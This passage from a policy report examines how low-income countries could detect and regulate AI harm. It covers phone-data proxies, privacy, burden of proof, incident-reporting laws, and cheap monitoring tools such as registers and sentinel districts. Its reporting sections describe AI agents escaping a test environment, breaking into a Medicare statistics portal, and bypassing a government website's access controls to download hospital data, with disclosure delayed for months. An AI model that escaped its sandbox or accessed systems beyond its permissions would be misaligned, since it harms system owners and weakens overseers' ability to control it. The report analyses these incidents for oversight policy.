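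But each of these proxies depended on official statistics. The Rwandan researchers interviewed subscribers to train their model and used a government survey to check it. Togo's satellite map relied on surveys in neighbouring countries, and Henderson and colleagues needed official GDP figures to estimate growth from light. If a country stops its surveys, its proxies will keep producing figures, but nobody will be able to measure how wrong they have become. Togo's model lost most of its advantage in about two years, and the Demographic and Health Surveys, which helped train and check these models, have lost their main funder.

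*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested a phone-based model on an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. The model identified the very poorest households nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption or wealth did, and combining phone and survey data was more accurate than using either alone. *Poverty Mapping*, a review published in July 2026, recommends phone data mainly for crises in which ordinary data are incomplete or out of date. The Togo researchers say their method should not replace traditional ones.

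These sources also mostly measure welfare or exposure, but a monitor of AI harm needs to know what a system did to people. Phone records can't show why the ministry stopped paying the widow, and they might not be accurate enough even to show that she is poor. A model that misses half of the poorest people is too inaccurate to check a scoring model that wrongly drops 5 per cent. The ministry's model also uses phone credit as an input, so a check based on phone spending would tend to repeat its mistakes.

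District averages would be more useful because they are more accurate than individual scores. If the benefit roll shrinks by a third in one district while phone spending there stays as low as before, that district is a good place to send interviewers. The records can also help find people to interview. Togo's researchers drew their survey sample from the phone network's logs, and 35 per cent of the people they called completed the interview. At the Rwandan cost of $14 an interview, a survey of 1,800 people would cost about $25,000.

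The remaining obstacle is access to the data. The Rwandan operator gave Blumenstock and colleagues its records on condition of anonymity, and other researchers can't obtain them. Togo's two operators supplied their records for a government programme during an emergency. A company can withdraw access after a change of management or an unfavourable finding, whereas a statistics office can usually repeat its own survey. Some governments could require companies to share data, but a poor country has little leverage over a foreign AI company.

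### The privacy of phone records

Call records show where people sleep, whom they call at night and whether they went to a protest, so a government that can use them to find the poor can also identify journalists' sources. The best-known case against using them in emergencies is *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016), by the lawyer Sean McDonald, about the outbreak in West Africa. McDonald argues that humanitarian organisations sought call records in Liberia without settling whether the law allowed it, and with little evidence that the data would help. Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are sick or have died, so a map of how a population moves reveals little about who has caught it.

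Aiken and colleagues replaced each phone number with a code and kept the data on secure university servers. They also got consent from the people they surveyed before linking their answers to their phone records, but they surveyed fewer than 9,000 people, and the records covered 5.8 million active numbers. They acknowledge that outsiders can often re-identify some of the people in coded data. Somebody who knows that a neighbour was at the market on Monday, at a clinic on Tuesday and in the capital on Friday may find that only one code matches those movements. Where phone numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possible numbers, so anyone who knows the formula for the codes can compute the code for every number and look people up, unless the formula includes a secret key.

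Releasing only totals is safer. *The NetMob2024 Dataset* (2024) gives researchers population densities and flows of people between places in four lower- and middle-income countries, all computed on the data company's secure platform. Another technique, *differential privacy*, adds random noise to each published total so that nobody can be sure whether any one person is in the data. If the noise is typically about 15, a total of 3,000 barely changes, but a total of 5 becomes meaningless. The noise therefore hides rare harms in small places, which are often what monitors are looking for.

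One of the researchers on the Rwandan study told GeekWire that the handling of such data still had "something of a 'Wild West' feel". McDonald's objection applies more strongly to monitoring than to aid. In Togo, poor people got money in return for the use of their records, and the researchers published the system's error rates. A monitor can offer much less to the people whose records it uses, so it should request much less data about them.

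An independent office could check how the invented ministry's model affected families without seeing any family's call records. It could ask 500 dropped families and 500 families still on the roll for permission to check their airtime spending, then send the two lists of phone numbers to the phone company. The company would return each group's average for the periods before and after the ministry began using the model. If spending fell by a fifth among the dropped families and held steady among the others, losing the benefit had probably hurt the dropped families. The office would still have to visit them to find out how many had been entitled to it.

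## Rules and institutions when harm cannot be counted well

Checking a random sample of dropped families takes weeks, gives a range instead of an exact figure, and covers only one system. In the meantime the invented ministry keeps scoring people, so somebody has to decide what happens to the widow before anyone knows the error rate. That decision depends largely on the *burden of proof*, meaning which side has to produce evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if neither side has any. The burden matters more where records are thin, and often decides the case there, because whoever has to prove something can't.

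At present the widow bears the burden of proof. Her payment stays stopped unless she can show an error, and she has neither the rules nor her file. If the ministry bore the burden, an official would have to visit a family and confirm that it was too well off before stopping its payments. Suppose the model drops 30,000 families a year, 20,000 of them wrongly, and each visit costs $20 with travel. Visiting them all would cost $600,000. If the visits took three months, the ministry would also pay about $600,000 to the 10,000 families who no longer qualified. In return, the 20,000 families who still qualified would keep $4.8 million a year.

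The ministry can choose between these rules without knowing the exact error rate. If a dollar is worth the same to the ministry as to the people removed, the visits are worth their cost whenever more than about 27 per cent of removals are wrong. At the 7.5 per cent that Telangana's recheck found among its applicants, a clear refusal letter and an easy appeal would be a better use of the money.

### Who must report

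A duty to report incidents shifts a small part of the burden to the company, which must disclose known failures but doesn't have to prove that its system is safe. According to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had made such reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. China's 2023 rule requires companies to report illegal content to the government, which is different from harm to users. Several American states have since passed their own laws.

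| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authorities in the member state where the incident occurred | 2 to 15 days | In practice, probably December 2027 |
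| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes a binding federal order of 9 October 2026 to report security incidents, but AiSeek is a news aggregator, so this needs confirming against an official text.

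The Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, in effect delays reporting under Article 73 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, explains that it postpones the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that test applies, providers of systems for the listed uses have no high-risk systems to report on.

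If the widow lived in the EU after that date, her ministry's model would be on the list, but her case would probably not trigger a report. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's 2025 draft guidance on Article 73 covers a breach of fundamental rights only if it significantly interferes with them on a large scale. Twenty thousand families would presumably be enough, but the company would know there were that many only if somebody had counted them, so even this duty depends on the missing figure.

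Seghir and van den Broek, of the consultancy RSM, note that an indirect causal link is enough under the same draft, as when an AI output nudges a person towards a harmful choice. A company therefore could not avoid the duty by blaming the clerk who entered the information.

The American laws address catastrophes. New York's applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as weapons and cyberattacks (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). It also covers loss of control over a model that injures someone. Kenya's health insurance formula is a linear regression that a laptop can fit in seconds, so it falls far outside such a law, whatever its effect on poor households.

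Even serious failures of the largest models can fall below these thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). OpenAI did notify the EU. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by the lawyers Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, finds that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. One reason is that the Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes its test.

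### The same harms in Lagos or Dhaka

All these duties are owed to authorities in Europe or the United States. The next table lists some harms that could happen in Nigeria or Bangladesh and shows whether anyone would have to report them to a government.

| Harm | Duty to report abroad | Duty to report to the local authorities |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign firm's model wrongly cuts off benefits | None, since the firm has not sold the model in the EU and it is not a frontier model | None specific to AI |
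| A user dies after a chatbot encourages self-harm | Possibly to the AI Office, under Article 55 | None |
| A fraudster clones a relative's voice | None | None on the AI company |
| An AI agent breaks into a ministry's server during a test | Possibly to the AI Office | None on the AI company in most countries |
| A chatbot company leaks users' conversations | Depends on whose data they are | Yes in Nigeria, to the data protection commission |

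The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death and doesn't specify that the person must have been in Europe. An AI company might therefore have to report a death in Dhaka to EU authorities even though nobody had to report it to the Bangladeshi authorities.

The leaked conversations are the main exception. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 requires organisations to report data breaches that put people at risk within 72 hours, and it covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Nigeria. This exception exists because governments agreed long ago on what a data breach is. The requirement doesn't help people whom an AI system harms without leaking data.

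### What happened in Australia

Wealth and good records do not ensure that a government is told about harm from AI. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

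OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of its agents' past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

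Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, running from the day OpenAI documented the breach, notice would have come 26 days earlier. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agency had noticed the intruder on its own, although its security centre works around the clock.

The government then announced a dedicated AI regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that don't quickly notify it of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, presents the reporting duty as settled. But the recommendation that the government accepted was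 only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

Other governments may have been in Australia's position without anybody knowing. By mid-October, OpenAI had publicly reported 19 incidents, most of which it discovered or disclosed months after they occurred. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the government. If its security team was small, a private email to a general inbox may be the only notice it got.

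A poor country could fix one part of this at almost no cost by publishing a single address for reports of AI and security failures and having someone read them every morning. Copying the penalties is harder, because a company that expects little revenue from a country can ignore its regulator or leave. Small countries would do better to set such a duty together, for example through the African Union.

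### Institutions that exist already

Most lower-income countries have no AI regulator, but many have several bodies that could deal with part of the problem.

Data protection authorities come closest. Under Kenya's law, an organisation that makes an important decision about someone by software alone must tell that person, who can then ask the organisation to reconsider. Nigeria's law contains a similar right. The word "alone" is a weak point, because a ministry could argue that people made the decision in the widow's case, where one clerk typed in her details and another may have stamped the result.

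Computer emergency teams handle cyberattacks. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, has encouraged every country to set one up and to share information across borders. These teams would be the natural place to send an email like the one OpenAI sent to Australia. But their role doesn't cover a model that penalises metal roofs, because the model is working as designed and no one has attacked it.

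The gap between these bodies is clearest in India. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reviews the country's telecoms law, the rules of its computer emergency team and its data protection law. All of them concentrate on cyberattacks and data breaches, so a phone company would not have to report that its AI spam filter had wrongly blocked ordinary calls. Avinash Agarwal works for India's telecoms department, so this is partly an insider's view.

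Health and consumer regulators have the right powers but may decide that software is outside their remit, as Kenya's medical device regulator did with Penda's clinical assistant. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 propose a national database of AI incidents to fill such gaps. If the database relies on reports from companies, it will miss incidents that companies don't notice.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but national practice is well behind it. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states they measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, which would fit 11 of 41 countries. No African country had an AI safety institute. Researchers have since formed an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of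 Cape Town, but it is an academic group with no regulatory powers.

### What reformers propose

Agarwal and Nene want India to add AI failures to its existing telecoms rules and name an existing agency to collect the reports. They think other countries without a general AI law could do the same, and they have also argued that the ITU should lead work on common international reporting standards. Nearly every government already belongs to the ITU, and it has a record of agreeing technical standards. But its contacts are telecoms ministries, which know little about benefits or clinics.

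Iradukunda proposes that African governments exchange incident information with national AI safety institutes, the international network that links them, and the EU's AI Office. She argues that this is in richer countries' own interest, because the chatbots that Boko Haram used are sold everywhere and a trick that gets past their safeguards in Nigeria will probably work in Europe too.

The AI Office would be a useful partner because it is becoming the main recipient of reports about the biggest products. It now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports about them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An agreement with it should benefit both sides. In the exchange Iradukunda describes, the clearest gain for other regions is early warning from Africa. In return, African governments should ask to be told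 about any report that concerns people in their own countries. American states may find that harder to promise, since New York has exempted its reports from its public records law.

Segun and colleagues propose five measures: policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly forum at the African Union. The tests depend least on records of harm, because a researcher can find out that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa before anyone follows it.

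*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety tests need to be done locally because most developers test their models under Western conditions and assume that the results carry over. The paper recommends open tools that others can extend, sharing methods and findings, and testing in tiers. For example, a health ministry might run 2,000 questions through a chatbot automatically and have nurses read only the 100 most worrying answers, which would take five hours in total at three minutes each.

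In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI every year, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI rules, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body takes reports of incidents. The panel can only summarise existing evidence, so unless somebody collects more in countries with thin records, its yearly summary will mostly describe harm elsewhere.

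None of these international proposals would uncover the widow's case, because they concern frontier models and chatbots, and a network of safety institutes will rarely take an interest in a company with one customer in one ministry. Most of the work of finding cases like hers has to be done in her own country.

### Tools that need little counting

The following costs are guesses for the invented country, meant to show which tools are cheap relative to the $4.8 million that wrongly dropped families lose. They assume $5,000 a year for an office worker, $20 for a home visit, and 30,000 removals a year across 50 districts.

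| Tool | What it takes | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of government AI systems | One officer | $5,000 |
| Refusal letters with a reason and an appeal form | 30,000 letters at $1 | $30,000 |
| Staged rollout with a comparison group | 1,260 home visits, once | $25,000 |
| Three sentinel districts | 1,800 home visits | $36,000 |
| Hotline in local languages | Two operators and airtime | $15,000 |

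The total is $111,000, or about 2 per cent of what the families lose.

Each entry in the register would give the system's name and register number, its provider, the decision it affects, the districts and dates of use, and how many people it has scored and how many it has refused. It would contain nothing about individuals. The register would supply the exposure figure for any later estimate, and it would have saved Tapasya from compiling her own list from press reports. Ministries may leave systems out, but the finance ministry could prevent much of that by refusing to pay invoices for software without a register number.

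**The contract.** Before it signs, a ministry has leverage over a provider that it will never have again. A clause in Telangana's original contract, for example, could have settled who was allowed to see the source code. For the scoring model, the contract should require:

- a log of every decision, with the facts entered, the score, the cut-off and the version of the model
- access to the formula and its weights for an auditor whom the ministry doesn't choose
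- notice before the provider changes the model
- a correction within 30 days when a family wins an appeal

Storage is not an obstacle to keeping the scores. If each record is two kilobytes, a year of monthly scores for 400,000 families takes up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. GovAI recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve.

The strongest clause puts the burden of proof on the ministry. If it can't produce the log for a refusal, the refusal should lapse and the payment should resume. Officials then have a reason to keep good records even if nobody inspects them.

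**Staged rollout.** The ministry has already scored everyone, but it could suspend the model for six months in a randomly chosen half of the country and go back to caseworkers there. Interviewers would then visit a random sample of families in both halves and count how many had wrongly lost the benefit. If caseworkers wrongly drop 2 per cent of families and the model 5 per cent, a sample of about 600 families in each half would probably show the difference, provided that neighbouring families were no more likely to have the same outcome than families living far apart.

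Neighbouring families are usually more alike than families who live far apart, so the choice of area matters more than the number of interviews. If the 50 districts are split into two groups of 25 and the similarity between neighbours (ρ) is 0.05, no sample would be large enough, because even thousands of extra interviews in the same 25 districts add almost no new information. If the ministry drew lots for 500 wards instead, about 630 families in each half would be enough.

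**Sentinel districts** borrow the idea of the health surveillance site. Staff would visit every family that the model drops in three districts, about 600 a year in each. The districts could be a town, a remote area and the one that flooded. Staff would find the church's metal roofs within weeks. The three districts could not yield a reliable national error rate, but year-round staff would also hear about other things, such as a new phone scam or a clinic where the nurse relies on a chatbot.

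If 8,000 people called the hotline in a year and each call took 20 minutes, two operators could handle the calls, and between them they might speak four languages. Callers who can't afford airtime could ring once and hang up, as poorer phone users in Rwanda already do, and an operator would call back.

Clerks need a reporting channel separate from the one for families' complaints. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely succeed at both teaching lessons and holding people to account, because people who fear a fine will not report their own mistakes. American aviation has at least eight separate voluntary reporting programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. In the ministry, a clerk who notices that the model keeps rejecting families from one village should be able to report it in confidence. A family's complaint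 should lead to a decision on its case.

### Measure first, or regulate first

Officials who are wary of new rules can argue as follows:

1. Rules on AI cost something, including the good that a delayed system would have done.
2. Without an estimate of the harm, nobody can tell whether a rule is worth its cost.
3. Officials can get such an estimate reasonably soon.
4. So the government should measure the harm first and regulate afterwards.

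Rules can also do harm. A ban on phone-based models would have left more of Togo's poorest people without money, even though the model made errors. But an estimate of harm may take years. Samagra Vedika had been in use for about eight years when the full investigation came out, and the reporters still could not establish its error rate. Some rules can be made before there is an estimate, such as requiring a decision log, which costs little and is almost always needed to estimate harm.

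Those who want rules now can argue this way:

1. AI systems may be doing serious harm that no record shows.
2. The providers and deployers know the most about it and have little reason to volunteer what they know.
3. A law can make them disclose it and stop the worst uses.
4. So the government should regulate now.

A state that can't register deaths may also be unable to enforce a licensing scheme for software, and a rule that only honest firms obey puts those firms at a disadvantage. Strict rules on official clinic software might also push nurses towards the chatbots on their own phones, which nobody monitors.

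The two sides disagree less when they separate rules that produce information from rules that restrict use. Registers, logs, refusal letters and appeals produce information, so they belong at the start, whichever side is right about the amount of harm. Bans and licences are harder to decide on because the decision has to be made while the amount of harm is unknown.

Suppose caseworkers wrongly drop 2 per cent of the 400,000 families, and the scoring model might wrongly drop either 5 per cent or 1 per cent. If the model is worse than the caseworkers, suspending it for six months would protect 12,000 families from losing a total of $1.44 million in benefits. If it is better, suspending it would cost 4,000 families a total of $480,000. Leaving out the caseworkers' pay, suspension is therefore the better choice if the chance that the model is worse exceeds one in four. After the first few dozen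 complaints about metal roofs, most people would put the chance higher than that. The case for suspension is stronger still when the harm can't be undone. A family can get its arrears back, but a child who left school for a year may not return.

### A separate AI register, or better general records

Money for monitoring is scarce, so a government may have to choose between general records and a special channel for AI complaints. The case for spending it on general records, and on clerks to keep them, is that a wrongful refusal, a death or a theft would show up in a good appeals file, death register or police file whether or not AI was involved. Victims usually don't know about the AI, so a special channel will miss them. A death register also helps with many other problems.

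The reasoning is sound but incomplete. To attribute a harm to an AI system, researchers need to know where and when the system was in use, and general records do not contain that information. Donors have also found that general records take decades to improve, while an officer could compile a first register of AI systems in a few months.

The case for a separate list of AI *incidents* is much weaker than the case for a list of AI *systems*. An incident list in the invented country would probably be skewed towards deepfakes, as the African records in the international databases are, whereas a list of systems can be compiled without victims coming forward.

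A government can join the two by printing the system's register number on every refusal letter. The widow wouldn't need to know what the number meant. A legal aid worker, a school or a household survey could copy it down, and the general records would then identify the system. This also fits Agarwal and Nene's advice to use an existing agency, because it adds one field to forms that the ombudsman, the police or the clinic already use. It won't work for scams or for chatbots that people use privately, because no office issues a letter in those cases.

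### When monitoring becomes surveillance

A government that collects information about AI harm may use it against people. Segun and colleagues describe facial recognition cameras in Uganda, which the police credited with more than 836 arrests, and activists' fears about similar cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe. They also cite a report that the Nigerian government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 to delete posts. The hotline's records would list people who have complained about a ministry. Monitoring armed groups' use of chatbots is riskier still, because a state that asks companies for terrorists' conversations can also ask for journalists' conversations.

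The tools differ in how much personal data they hold. The register holds none, and the decision log holds only what the ministry already has on file. Interviewers in a staged rollout or a sentinel district need names while they work, but they can destroy the list once they have checked it. The hotline collects the most sensitive data, so a legal aid group or a university could run it instead of the government, pass on only the cases that callers want passed on, and delete the rest after a year.

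A determined government can still seize the files or pressure the university. Where that is likely, the hotline should not collect names, and callers could instead give the number on their refusal letter. This makes cases harder to follow up, but people who are afraid will not call if they have to identify themselves. For harm from chatbots, it is safer to ask companies for national totals than for users' conversations.

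### Categories from elsewhere

Donors and foreign regulators will want the invented country to record harm by their own definitions, some of which don't suit a small economy. California and New York both use a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while Ireri and colleagues define severe economic harm as a loss of 5 per cent of a country's GDP. In any country with a GDP below $20 billion, such as Togo or Burundi, a loss can therefore be severe by their definition and still fall below the American threshold. Neither threshold covers the widow, because the dropped families lose $4.8 million, which is about 0.05 per cent of GDP in a country with a GDP of $10 billion.

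Categories can also be too broad to show what kind of harm occurred. Segun and colleagues report that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during Ethiopia's Tigray war. The OECD's definition would class this as harm to communities, the same category as damage to a neighbourhood park. An Ethiopian office would want to know which groups the posts set against each other, and in which town, to decide whom to warn.

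A good reply to this complaint is that countries need shared categories to exchange information. If each country had its own, nobody could tell that a chatbot was failing in the same way in Kano and in Dhaka. Drug regulators can pool reports from around the world only because they use the same terms for symptoms such as a rash.

A short form can serve both purposes. Every country would fill in a few fields the same way (date, place, system, provider and type of harm under the OECD's classification), and another field would record what happened in the caller's own words. After the first 200 cases, local staff could read these accounts and draw up their own categories. The operator who takes the widow's call would write that a church had paid for the roof. Someone else could later decide whether that is harm to property, a violation of her rights or both, which would take a few minutes per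 case.
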